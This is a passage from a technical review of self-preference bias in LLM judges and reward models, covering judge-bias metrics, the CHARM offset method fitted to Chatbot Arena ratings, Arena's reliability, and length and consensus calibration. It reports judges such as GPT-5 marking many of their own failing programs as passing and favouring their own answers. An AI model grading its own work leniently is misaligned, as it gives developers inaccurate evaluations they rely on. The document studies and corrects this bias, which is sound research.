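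$$\text{ratio}(J) = \frac{O(J,J)}{\text{average of } O(J,G) \text{ over unrelated generators } G}$$

A ratio of 1 means the judge shows no self-preference, and a ratio of 2 means it overlooks its own failures twice as often as other models' failures. The average excludes models from the judge's own family, because favouritism towards them would hide its self-preference.

The researchers tested 12 judges on three benchmarks. IFEval checks whether answers follow simple instructions. For LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the judge had to say whether a program would pass each of 5,685 tests. HealthBench has no objective answers, so the researchers used a majority vote of five large judges as the reference.

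| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 | 1.17 | 0.80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.06 | 2.21 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
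| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.71 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |

Objective criteria don't prevent self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, eight judges had ratios clearly above 1. The evidence from IFEval is much weaker. All but one of the ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 came from just 32 failed criteria, of which it overlooked seven.

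GPT-5 was the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench, with 97% of its verdicts correct, yet its ratio there was 20. Its own programs failed 337 tests, and it marked 128 of those (38%) as passed. For unrelated generators, it marked an average of 1.9% of failed tests as passed, which makes the ratio about 20. Those 128 mistakes barely affected its accuracy because they were only 0.2% of the roughly 68,000 verdicts it gave across the 12 generators.

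A high ratio can therefore go with a small distortion of the final scores. Had GPT-5 treated its own failures like those of unrelated models, it would have overlooked about 6 of them instead of 128. The difference adds about 2 percentage points to its own pass rate. Llama 4 Maverick had a ratio of only 1.34, but it failed far more tests and overlooked 78% of its own failures, compared with 58% of other models'. By the same calculation, it gave itself more than 7 extra points. The difference in rates multiplied by the number of failures is more useful than the ratio for correcting a leaderboard.

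GPT-5's mistakes may also be harder to spot than those of weaker models. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one rival at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. These figures come from only 209 and 247 tests and have wide margins of error, but even the lowest plausible value for the Claude comparison is about 3. How hard the mistakes are to spot seems to explain only part of GPT-5's ratio.

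### Outside judges as the standard

Most open-ended tasks have no checkable answer, so *Beyond the Surface* uses the majority verdict of three outside models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as the "gold" standard. The *DBG score* is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold judges give them.

When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B, it gave itself a win rate of 52.3%. The gold judges gave Qwen 54.5%, so its DBG score is −2.2 points, which means that Qwen slightly underrated its own answers by the gold judges' standard. Comparing Qwen's figure only with the 50.0% that Llama gave it would have suggested that Qwen favoured itself.

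In theory, the score depends on the quality gap *δ* between the two answers and the bonus *b* that the judge gives its own:

$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(\delta + b)] - \mathbb{E}[\sigma(\delta)]$$

Here *σ* is the Bradley-Terry function and the average is over prompts. The subtraction doesn't completely remove the influence of quality. A bonus of 0.5 adds about 12 percentage points to a judge's win rate if the answers are equally good (*δ* = 0), but less than 2 points if the judge's own answers are much better (*δ* = 3). A strong judge facing a weak rival can have a low DBG score because it has little room to inflate its win rate, so scores are only comparable when the contests are about equally close.

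The bigger problem is that the method is circular. It measures a judge's bias against gold judges that have biases of their own, and assumes that these are small or cancel out. Suppose a model deserves to win 50% of its contests but awards itself 60%. If the gold judges share most of its preferences and award it 57%, its DBG score is 3 points instead of 10.

HealthBench provides some evidence of how much this matters. GPT-oss-120B was one of the five judges whose votes formed the reference, and with its vote included, its harmful self-preference ratio was 1.00, which suggests no bias. When Pombal and colleagues left its family out of the reference, the ratio rose to 1.26. GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67, while those of most other judges hardly changed. Leaving out related models is easy when the model family is known, but it doesn't help if judges from different companies learned the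 same preferences from shared training data.

Human judgements provide a check that does not depend on another model. *Beyond the Surface* compares its gold judges with human annotators on 100 prompts. The annotators gave Llama 3.1 70B a 63% win rate against a smaller model from the same family, and the gold judges gave it 66%. The two agreed on 74 of the 100 individual pairs. The similar win rates suggest that the gold judges have no large bias, but several of the study's DBG scores for larger models are only 2 or 3 points, no bigger than the difference between the gold judges' and annotators' win rates.

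Spiliopoulou and colleagues use human scores directly. In simplified form, their regression predicts a judge's score as

$$\text{judge's score} = \beta \times \text{human score} + \gamma\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda\,[\text{same family}]$$

with further terms for the judge's overall leniency and for the aspect of quality being scored. The term *γ* measures self-preference, and *λ* measures family preference separately. With *β* = 0.8 and *γ* = 0.25, a judge would give its own answer 0.49 if humans scored it 0.3, and give another model's answer 0.48 if humans scored it 0.6. Its scores would suggest a tie between two answers of very different quality, but the regression would recover the bonus of 0.25.

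Human ratings are expensive and also biased, for example towards certain formats. For reward models, researchers can use existing public votes instead of collecting new annotations, as the Mismatch Degree does.

### Are more capable judges fairer?

How much self-preference researchers find depends heavily on how they measure it. In *Beyond the Surface*, Qwen models of different sizes judged their own answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a DBG score of 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter model had a score of 2.1. The study therefore recommends larger models as judges.

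But a judge that guesses will also have a high DBG score if its answers usually deserve to lose. Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed the study's data with their control and found this in the smallest Qwen model. When the gold judges preferred the other answer, it still voted for its own 49.8% of the time, but it chose other models' losing answers about as often, leaving a self-preference of −0.2 points. The 32-billion-parameter version was a better judge and voted for its own losing answers only 22.3% of the time, but 11.9 points of that remained after the control, so it clearly favoured itself.

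*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared only answers of similar quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 prompts on a scale from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, with each pair presented in both orders.

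The researchers measured a judge's bias as how often it chose its own answer in both presentation orders, minus a baseline. The baseline was how often the same judge chose a given answer in both orders when comparing equally good answers from two other models. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest bias of the 20 judges, at +0.307, because it chose its own answers 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at −0.229, because it chose its own answers 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%.

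To measure skill, the researchers gave each judge 100 pairs of answers with scores at least 2.5 points apart. Thirteen judges picked the better answer at least 80% of the time. Of these, six clearly favoured themselves, four clearly favoured other models, and three were close to neutral. The quality of a model's own answers didn't predict its bias either. A developer therefore can't assume that a capable judge is fair, and has to test for bias separately.

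This method also has a circularity problem, because it uses scores from GPT-5 and Gemini to identify equally good answers. The two models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the largest difference that the method treats as equal. Human experts agreed with the models' grouping for 79.8% of pairs in a sample chosen to be difficult. The set of 20 also includes two of Google's Gemma models, so any preference Gemini has for related models would affect their results.

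The baseline also removes less than the researchers suggest. They meant it to cancel out general preferences in style, but it counts every pair of outside answers in both orders. It therefore measures how consistent a judge's verdicts are when the order changes, not which style the judge prefers. A judge that prefers bullet points and uses many of them would still appear to favour itself. This is a generator preference, but it doesn't show that the judge recognises its own work.

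Yang and colleagues also tried a correction that only changes the prompt. The judge picks a winner separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that wins most of the five wins overall. Across four judges that strongly favoured their own answers, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, without much loss of accuracy on easy pairs. The reduction for LongCat was 69.9%, so the other three judges improved much less on average.

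A judge's bias can change direction between tasks. In this study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured other models' answers over its own on general prompts, but on LiveCodeBench it missed its own failures 1.78 times as often as those of unrelated models. Llama 4 Maverick graded its own answers more harshly on HealthBench and more leniently in coding. A correction based on how a judge grades its own chat answers could therefore make its verdicts on code less fair.

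## Score offsets fitted to human win rates

If a grader gives one generator too much credit, we can subtract the excess from that generator's scores, but it is hard to know how much to subtract. Zhu and colleagues estimate the amount from the public votes on Chatbot Arena. Their method, CHARM, finds the score offset that would make a reward model's win rate for a generator match the win rate implied by the generator's Arena rating.

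### How CHARM works

The developer starts with two generators that both have Arena ratings: one that the reward model seems to overrate, and a reference. Zhu and colleagues mostly used Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO as the overrated generator and GPT-4o-mini as the reference. Both answer the same 20,000 prompts, and the reward model scores every answer. Let *m<sub>i</sub>* be the overrated generator's score on prompt *i* minus the reference's score. The Bradley-Terry function turns each margin into a win probability, and the average over all *N* prompts is the reward model's win rate for the overrated generator:

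$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(m_i)$$

The Elo formula supplies the target rate *P*. CHARM then looks for the offset Δ that minimises the squared error

$$\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(m_i+\Delta) - P\right)^2$$

A larger offset always gives a higher average, so exactly one value brings the error to zero. The developer adds this offset to the overrated generator's scores and relabels the pairs, marking the answer that now has the higher score as chosen. The reward model then trains on the relabelled pairs for one pass.

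Suppose there are only three prompts, with margins of 3, 1 and −0.5, and the Elo ratings imply a win rate of 0.40. The reward model's margins imply a win rate of 0.69, and adding an offset of about −1.74 to each margin lowers it to 0.40.

| Original margin | Win probability | Label | Margin with offset | Win probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.95 | Win | 1.26 | 0.78 | Win |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | Win | −0.74 | 0.32 | Loss |
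| −0.5 | 0.38 | Loss | −2.24 | 0.10 | Loss |
| Average | 0.69 | 2 wins in 3 | | 0.40 | 1 win in 3 |

Only the second label flips. In general, a negative offset reverses the pairs that the overrated generator won by less than the size of the offset and doesn't change the pairs it won by more.

The offset is fitted to win probabilities, but each label is a hard win or loss, so the average win probability can differ from the share of pairs labelled as wins. With three pairs, the difference between 40% and 33% is unavoidable, but the gap can also be large in a big dataset. If every margin were −0.4 after the offset, the average win probability would be 0.40, yet the overrated generator would lose every pair. A developer who wanted the labels to match a 40% target could instead subtract the 60th-percentile margin from every margin, which would leave 40% of the pairs as wins.

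The developer uses the offset only to relabel the training data. The finished reward model takes a prompt and an answer as input, with no indication of who wrote the answer, and adds no constant to anyone's score. It has to learn from the flipped labels which features of the text it was overrating. The correction can therefore work on anonymous answers and might also work on other generators whose answers share those features, but the developer doesn't control which features the reward model learns to penalise.

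### Mismatch Degree

To decide whether a reward model needs correcting, Zhu and colleagues use the *Mismatch Degree*, which is the gap between the two win rates divided by the largest gap possible:

$$\text{MD} = \frac{|\hat{P} - P|}{\max(P,\ 1-P)}$$

In the example with three prompts, this ratio is 0.29/0.60, or about 0.48. The Skywork reward model gave the Gemma model a win rate of 79% when Gemma's rating implied 42%, so its ratio is 0.37/0.58, or about 0.64.

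Mismatch Degree uses an absolute value, so a generator that the grader underrates can have the same score as one that it overrates. The measure also doesn't separate bias from lack of skill. A grader that picked winners at random would give the Gemma model a 50% win rate and have a Mismatch Degree of about 0.14 without favouring any model.

Zhu and colleagues had six LLM judges compare answers from Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO and DeepSeek-V3 to 1,000 prompts, in shuffled order. The published figures imply that the Gemma model should have won about 29% of the time.

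| Judge | Gemma model's win rate | Mismatch Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 0.525 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 0.296 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 43% | 0.204 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 39% | 0.143 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21% | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 0.070 |

Skywork-Critic clearly overrated the Gemma model. Llama's verdicts split 500 to 499, just as guessing would produce, so its higher-than-expected figure is weak evidence of a preference. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training models to reason may reduce the bias, since DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B came closest to the target, though both slightly underrated the Gemma model. DeepSeek-R1 also shares a base model with DeepSeek-V3, so family preference could have contributed to its result.

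The best evidence that preference optimisation causes the overrating comes from comparing the Gemma model with its parent, Gemma-2-9b-it, which is the same size and differs only in lacking the extra SimPO training. Against GPT-4o-mini, the Skywork reward model had a Mismatch Degree of 0.155 for the parent and 0.639 for the tuned version. The tuning raised the reward model's scores far more than it raised voters' preference for the answers. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the cause is preference data labelled by language models, which would train generators to match graders' preferences. They didn't test this directly, which would require several models tuned on human and machine labels.

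### Results on five reward models

Zhu and colleagues applied CHARM to five reward models and tested them on RM-Bench, a benchmark in which a grader picks the better of two answers that often differ only slightly in content. As a control, they trained each reward model on the same pairs with its uncorrected labels.

| Reward model | Mismatch Degree | Chat: original | Chat: control | Chat: CHARM | Overall: original | Overall: control | Overall: CHARM |
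|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.639 | 68.7 | 68.9 | 73.9 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| FsfairX | 0.554 | 62.5 | 63.1 | 64.5 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 68.5 |
| Mistral | 0.528 | 60.8 | 61.4 | 63.2 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| GRM | 0.508 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 69.0 |
| BTRM | 0.162 | 60.0 | 58.5 | 60.2 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 66.0 |

Skywork gained 5.2 points on chat, the largest improvement in any subject. The average overall gain was only 0.74 points, because maths, code and safety scores hardly changed. The control gained 0.1 points on average, as expected, because labels from a reward model's own scores give it no new information. The comparison shows that the flipped labels produced most of the gain, but it doesn't show that CHARM is better than other sources of new information.

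BTRM lost 0.3 points overall. Its Mismatch Degree of 0.162 is barely above the 0.14 that a coin toss would give, so it may never have favoured the Gemma model. Zhu and colleagues recommend CHARM only where the mismatch is large. They also held the Skywork reward model fixed and varied the supposedly overrated generator. The overall gain was 1.6 points for the SimPO model, between 0.5 and 0.8 for three generators with mismatches from 0.088 to 0.225, and almost nothing for two Llama models with mismatches below 0.05. These results fit their advice, although only the SimPO model had a large mismatch.

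RM-Bench also divides its comparisons by style. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons, the styles match in the normal ones, and the worse answer is more elaborate in the hard ones. Averaged over the five reward models, CHARM improved results by 1.5 points on the easy comparisons and 1.4 on the normal ones, but worsened them by 0.5 on the hard ones, where three of the five models did worse than before. If CHARM worked mainly by reducing reward models' bias toward attractive formatting, the hard comparisons should have improved most.

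CHARM reduced the Skywork reward model's Mismatch Degree for the original pair from 0.639 to 0.03, which puts the Gemma model's win rate within about two percentage points of its target. The difference between probabilities and hard labels evidently did little harm in this case. Zhu and colleagues then scored answers from 24 generators and compared the implied win rates with the Elo ratings. The two agreed better after correction, including in contests against Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Mistral Large, which were not used in the fitting. This suggests that the correction doesn't make the grader's scores for other generators less accurate. A harder test would use other small models that had gone through preference optimisation, but many of those have no Arena rating.

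A developer could skip the ratings and train directly on the votes. Zhu and colleagues tried this with a public set of about 55,000 Arena contests. The Skywork reward model's overall score fell from 69.9 to 60.4 and its safety score from 95.9 to 71.7, while its Mismatch Degree fell only to 0.459. They explain that such datasets contain too few contests involving the generator that needs correcting. An Elo rating also uses indirect evidence, because a model's results against one opponent help predict how it will do against others. The safety score probably fell for a different reason, which may be that voters seldom reward a refusal, even where the benchmark requires one.

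These benchmarks don't measure agreement with individual people. Frick, Li and colleagues, in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, collected 16,038 Arena preference pairs covering 20 generators for that purpose. Testing CHARM on these pairs could show whether it brings a reward model closer to individual votes or only to the average win rate.

The effect on models trained with a grader is also uncertain. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses a fixed set of chosen and rejected answers. They leave reinforcement learning to future work. It is a harder test, because the model keeps producing new answers and can learn to produce whatever the reward model still overrates.

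### What a single offset can miss

Shifting all of a generator's scores by a constant can't change the order of its own answers. If the reward model scores a padded answer above a concise one from the same generator, subtracting 1.74 from both leaves the padded one ahead. This would be harmless if the reward model overrated every answer equally, but generator preference probably comes from habits that appear in only some answers.

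In that case CHARM can flip the wrong labels. If the first answer in the three-pair example received 5.3 undeserved points and the other two received none, the fair margins would be −2.3, 1 and −0.5, which also give an average win probability of 0.40. The correct labels would be loss, win, loss, so only the first original label was wrong. CHARM's offset produces the right win rate, but it keeps that mistake, because the win was too large to reverse, and adds another by flipping the second pair, where the win was deserved.

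The benchmark gains suggest that this isn't what usually happens, at least in chat. Still, an offset works best when the undeserved credit is spread evenly across a generator's answers. The credit may vary by subject, for example if a reward model overrates a generator's stories but not its code. Zhu and colleagues also tested separate offsets for different categories of prompt, which addresses differences between categories but not within them. Each category's target also rests on fewer votes. Methods that adjust scores by features of the answer, such as its length, can adjust two answers from the same generator by different amounts.

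To correct several generators at once, Zhu and colleagues fitted offsets for four generators together, bringing all their win rates against each other as close as possible to the Elo predictions. Four generators have six pairings but only three independent differences between offsets, so usually no set of offsets matches every prediction, and the fit minimises the squared error instead. The Skywork reward model scored 71.6 overall with the joint fit and 71.5 with the ordinary version.

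The correction lowered the ratio of emojis in preferred answers to emojis in rejected ones from 2.38 to 0.61. This may be an overcorrection, with the reward model going from favouring emojis to penalising them. Human voters seem nearly indifferent to emojis. In a regression on Arena votes from April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports a coefficient of −0.0039 for the number of emojis, compared with 0.2381 for answer length.

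But the ratio can fall below 1 even if the grader gives emojis no weight. If almost all the emojis came from the Gemma model, and it won 42% of its contests, as its rating implies, the ratio would be 0.42/0.58, or 0.72. On the same assumption, a ratio of 0.61 corresponds to a win rate of 38%, which would be a small overshoot. Adding emojis to otherwise identical answers would show whether the retrained reward model penalises them.

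### Chatbot Arena as a human standard

CHARM's offsets can only be as good as the human win rates they are fitted to, which come from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena and now Arena). Anyone can enter a prompt there, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Critics say that voters reward style, that many don't read carefully, and that large developers have advantages.

How much these criticisms matter for CHARM depends on the size of the error. GPT-4o-mini was 56 points ahead of the Gemma model in the ratings Zhu and colleagues used. The table gives the Gemma model's target win rate if part of that lead were undeserved.

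| Undeserved part of GPT-4o-mini's lead | Target for the Gemma model |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| 11 points | 44% |
| 30 points | 46% |
| 100 points | 56% |
| 286 points | 79% |

The ratings would have to be wrong by 286 points to justify the 79% win rate given by the Skywork reward model. Rating errors could much more easily explain smaller mismatches. If BTRM overrated the Gemma model at all, it gave the model a win rate of about 51%, which a rating error of 66 points would explain.

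**Style.** The people who run the site have themselves shown that style affects the ratings. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added features of the answers to the usual Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z)$$

Here *β* is a model's strength, *z* holds the differences in style between the two answers, and *γ* is the effect of those differences on voters. The style features are length, which had by far the largest effect, and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. The length feature is the difference between the answers' lengths divided by their combined length, so 20 extra tokens count for much more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one.

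With these controls, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time. It is CHARM's reference generator, so its rating may have set the Gemma model's target too low. However, the Gemma model's rating may also owe something to style, and the target depends only on the difference between the two ratings. Arena publishes its text ratings with and without style control, so a developer can fit the offset to either. Ordinary ratings bring the reward model closer to voters' choices. Style-controlled ratings should be closer to the substance of the answers, though longer answers are sometimes better because they explain more, and the regression can't separate added explanation from padding.

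*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed criticism, based on 2 million contests and 243 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They found that a few large developers could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high, and in the paper's simulations this advantage could exceed 100 points.

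Arena replied that the size of that advantage depended on a spread of scores that Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. By its own analysis, testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each adds about 11 points, and the bonus disappears as new votes arrive. The lower figure is plausible as an estimate of luck alone. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error is about 6 Elo points, and the luckiest of 50 equally good versions would on average score about 2.2 standard errors, or 14 points, too high.

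Even without luck, choosing the highest scorer among versions that really differ selects whatever voters like, and fresh votes won't remove that advantage. One example is the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in the Arena. The site said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version to optimise for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). A developer who fitted an offset to that version's rating would be using the wrong target for the public version.

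Singh and colleagues also argued that access to Arena data helps developers tailor their models to the Arena. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena fairly objected that ArenaHard uses an LLM judge and a fixed set of 500 prompts, so the experiment is weak evidence about human votes. The result still shows that a model can learn to do well on Arena-style prompts, but it is unknown whether voters would notice the same improvement.

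The two sides also disagreed about how much of the data goes to open models. Singh and colleagues' figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding their 29.7% for models with public weights gives 38.6%, close to the 40.9% that Arena reported. The removal of models is a more serious problem for CHARM. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that had stopped appearing without notice, while the official list had 47, and open models were more likely to disappear. The rating of a model that leaves early is based on fewer votes, and on opponents and prompts from an earlier period. Small research models, which CHARM most needs to correct, are especially likely to have such ratings.

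**The quality of the votes.** Surge AI, which has a commercial interest because it sells human-labelled data, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The votes are still not random, because random votes would give all models about the same rating, and the generators in Zhu and colleagues' study ranged from 990 to 1285. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that voters respond to how persuasive an answer seems to a typical user, and that this differs from performance on long, consequential tasks. Careless votes alone would do limited damage to CHARM. If a fifth of the votes were random, a true win rate of 40% would appear as 42%.

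Ratings near the top of the leaderboard can be very fragile. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) used an approximation to find the most influential votes, then removed them and recalculated the ratings exactly. Removing 0.003% of the votes, or about two in 57,000, was enough to change the top model. This is a worst case because it requires removing exactly the right votes, and it concerns models with almost equal ratings. A 56-point gap is much harder to reverse. Huang and colleagues also found that ratings from human votes were no more fragile overall than ratings from LLM judges, so replacing the voters with a judge wouldn't solve the problem.

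Arena has changed its methods in response to some of these criticisms. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), it now gives less weight to very frequent pairings, filters out users with anomalous voting patterns, and marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model receives enough votes after its release. In July 2025 it tightened its limits on repeated prompts, which filter out about 10% of votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) says the ranking code and a fraction of the data are public.

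Such changes, and new votes, move the ratings that CHARM depends on. Zhu and colleagues repeated their main experiment with newer ratings, in which GPT-4o-mini had gained 43 points and the Gemma model 62, narrowing the gap from 57 points to 38 and raising the target win rate from about 42% to 45%. The Skywork reward model's overall score barely changed, from 71.5 to 71.4, although its chat score fell by 1.4 points. An offset therefore doesn't need refitting after every leaderboard update.

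Developers need to check where a rating comes from. Since July 2026, Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) has listed AutoEvals, which ranks models using reward models trained on millions of Arena preferences. If those reward models overrate generators trained with preference optimisation, an offset fitted to AutoEvals rankings would give the next grader the same bias.

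## Calibrating scores after grading

CHARM corrects a reward model by retraining it. Most developers can't retrain a proprietary LLM judge, and they may not want to retrain a reward model that mostly works well. They can instead adjust the grader's scores or verdicts afterwards. Some methods distinguish undeserved credit from real quality by using measurable features of the answers, others by comparing several judges, and others by using human labels.

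### Removing the effect of length

The cheapest methods need only the grader's scores and a feature such as the length of each answer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied this idea to the AlpacaEval leaderboard. They fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts, which in simplified form is

$$P(m \text{ beats the baseline on prompt } x) = \sigma(\theta_m + \phi\,\Delta L + \delta_x)$$

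Here *θ<sub>m</sub>* is the strength of generator *m*, Δ*L* is the difference in length between its answer and the baseline's, and *δ<sub>x</sub>* accounts for the prompt. Setting Δ*L* to zero in the regression gives a corrected win rate, which estimates how often the generator would win if both answers were equally long.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, compared the original and corrected win rates with an early Arena ranking. The correction raised the rank correlation from 0.927 to 0.975. It also made the leaderboard harder to game. A measure of how much a model's win rate changes when a developer tells it to be brief or wordy fell from 27.9% to 11.0%.

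The AlpacaEval regression has to know which generator wrote each answer and which prompt it was for. Huang and colleagues developed a more general version that works on any batch of scored answers. They assume that a reward model's score for an answer *x* is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on some measurable feature *c*:

$$r(x) = r^{*}(x) + b(c(x))$$

If *c* is length, the simplest estimate of the bias is the average score of all answers of about the same length. Suppose a reward model gives a 2,000-character answer 5.0 and an 800-character answer 4.4, while answers of around those lengths average 4.1 and 3.0 respectively. The longer answer's estimated advantage from length is therefore 1.1 points. Subtracting this from the original margin of 0.6 gives −0.5, so the shorter answer ranks higher after correction.

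The result depends on how wide a range of lengths is treated as "about the same". A narrow range may contain too few answers, and a wide one may hide real changes in the bias. The researchers' preferred version therefore fits a separate straight line around each length, giving more weight to answers of similar length and less to outliers. It needs only a few hundred answers to fit and corrects 300,000 scores in about 30 seconds on one processor.

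Averaged over 33 reward models, this version raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench by 2.93 points, or by 3.11 when combined with a fixed penalty per character. The fixed penalty alone raised it by about 2.2. Few reward models did worse after the correction, and none lost much more than a point. But the shorter answer is the correct one in 60% of RewardBench's pairs, and in 90% of those in its hardest chat category, so almost anything that makes a grader favour shorter answers will help on this benchmark. The average gain was in fact highest when the researchers subtracted 1.4 times the bias they had estimated.

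A better test is whether a corrected reward model ranks generators as people do. Huang and colleagues used eight reward models with a strong length bias to rank 184 generators. After the correction, all eight agreed better with an Arena ranking that was also adjusted for length. For FsfairX, one of the reward models in the CHARM experiments, the correlation rose from 0.869 to 0.961. Agreement with the ordinary Arena ranking rose for six reward models and fell for two, in one case from 0.868 to 0.822. Arena voters also like long answers, so removing a grader's preference for length can make it agree less with their votes.

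The correction also helped in training. Llama 3 8B Instruct, trained with DPO on FsfairX's original scores, had a length-controlled win rate of 41.8% on AlpacaEval, and its answers averaged 2,404 characters. Training on corrected scores raised the win rate to 51.4% and cut the average length to 1,867 characters. In three other combinations of generator and reward model, the win rate rose by between 7 and 10 points.

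The same method works for formatting. Using the number of headings, lists and bold phrases as the feature raised RewardBench scores by 1.86 points on average. Correcting for length and formatting together raised them by 2.58 points, less than correcting for length alone, perhaps because the two features overlap. Neither correction removes a preference for familiar wording. To correct for that, someone would have to measure familiarity and include it as a feature.

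### Why generator identity can't replace length

Using the generator's name as the feature would remove any real difference in quality between generators along with the grader's preference, because the developer would subtract each generator's average score from the scores of its outputs.

Suppose a grader gives generator A's answers an average of 6 points and generator B's an average of 4. A is better by 1.5 points, and the other 0.5 comes from the grader's bias towards A. Subtracting each generator's average from its scores removes the whole 2-point gap, so the two generators come out level. The grader's scores would be the same if A were 0.5 points better and the bias were 1.5, so more scoring by the same grader could not distinguish the two cases.

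For length, Huang and colleagues can avoid this problem by assuming that long and short answers are equally good on average. That is a reasonable approximation for a broad mix of prompts, but they note that it fails for some sets, such as prompts that all ask for a brief answer, and suggest scaling the correction up or down in those cases. The corresponding assumption for generators would be that they are all equally good, but leaderboards exist to measure how they differ. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, for example, removes the length term from its regression but keeps the strength term *θ<sub>m</sub>*. Any favouritism that doesn't come from length stays in *θ<sub>m</sub>*, along with the generator's real strength.

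The length correction and Arena's style control have a milder form of the same problem, because length sometimes reflects real quality. The extra information has to come from outside the grader. CHARM uses Arena ratings, but a new or specialised model may not have one.

### Adjusting judges towards a consensus

When there are no human data, a judge's scores can be calibrated against those of other judges. In *UDA* (Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment), Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to move each judge's ratings towards the average of ten judges.

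UDA works by changing how Elo ratings respond to each verdict. Normally, after a judge compares generators *i* and *j*, the rating of *i* changes by

$$K\,(r_{ij} - \hat{p}_{ij})$$

where *r<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, *p̂<sub>ij</sub>* is the win probability that the current ratings imply, and *K* is a constant, here 32. A win against an equally rated opponent is worth 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points. UDA replaces *K* with a value chosen for each comparison, and replaces the win or loss with a number between 0 and 1. If the network chose *K* = 20 and a result of 0.6, the same win would be worth only 2 points.

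The network sets these values using evidence that the judge may be biased. To provide this evidence, the judge also answers the prompt, and a language model called BERT converts all three answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content and style. The network's inputs measure how similar the two competing answers are to each other and to the judge's answer. If the winning answer closely resembles the judge's, the network can learn to give the win less weight.

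The training target *G* is the list of the generators' ordinary Elo ratings, averaged over the judges. With *R*<sup>(*k*)</sup> for the adjusted ratings from judge *k* and *R̄* for their average, the loss is

$$a\sum_k \lVert R^{(k)} - G\rVert^2 \;+\; b\,\lVert \bar{R} - G\rVert^2 \;+\; c\sum_k \left(1 - \rho(R^{(k)}, G)\right)$$

The first term penalises each judge's distance from the consensus, the second keeps the average of the adjusted ratings close to it, and the third rewards a high correlation *ρ* between the two lists. The constants *a*, *b* and *c* weight the terms, none of which includes human opinion.

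Zhang and colleagues trained the network on 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, with the same ten models as both generators and judges. They then tested it without retraining on 100 new prompts that people had also judged. The correction reduced the average standard deviation of a generator's ratings across judges from 194 to 71 points. Judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 21% below to 56% above the other judges' average before the correction, and from 15% below to 4% above it afterwards. The average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.651 to 0.812.

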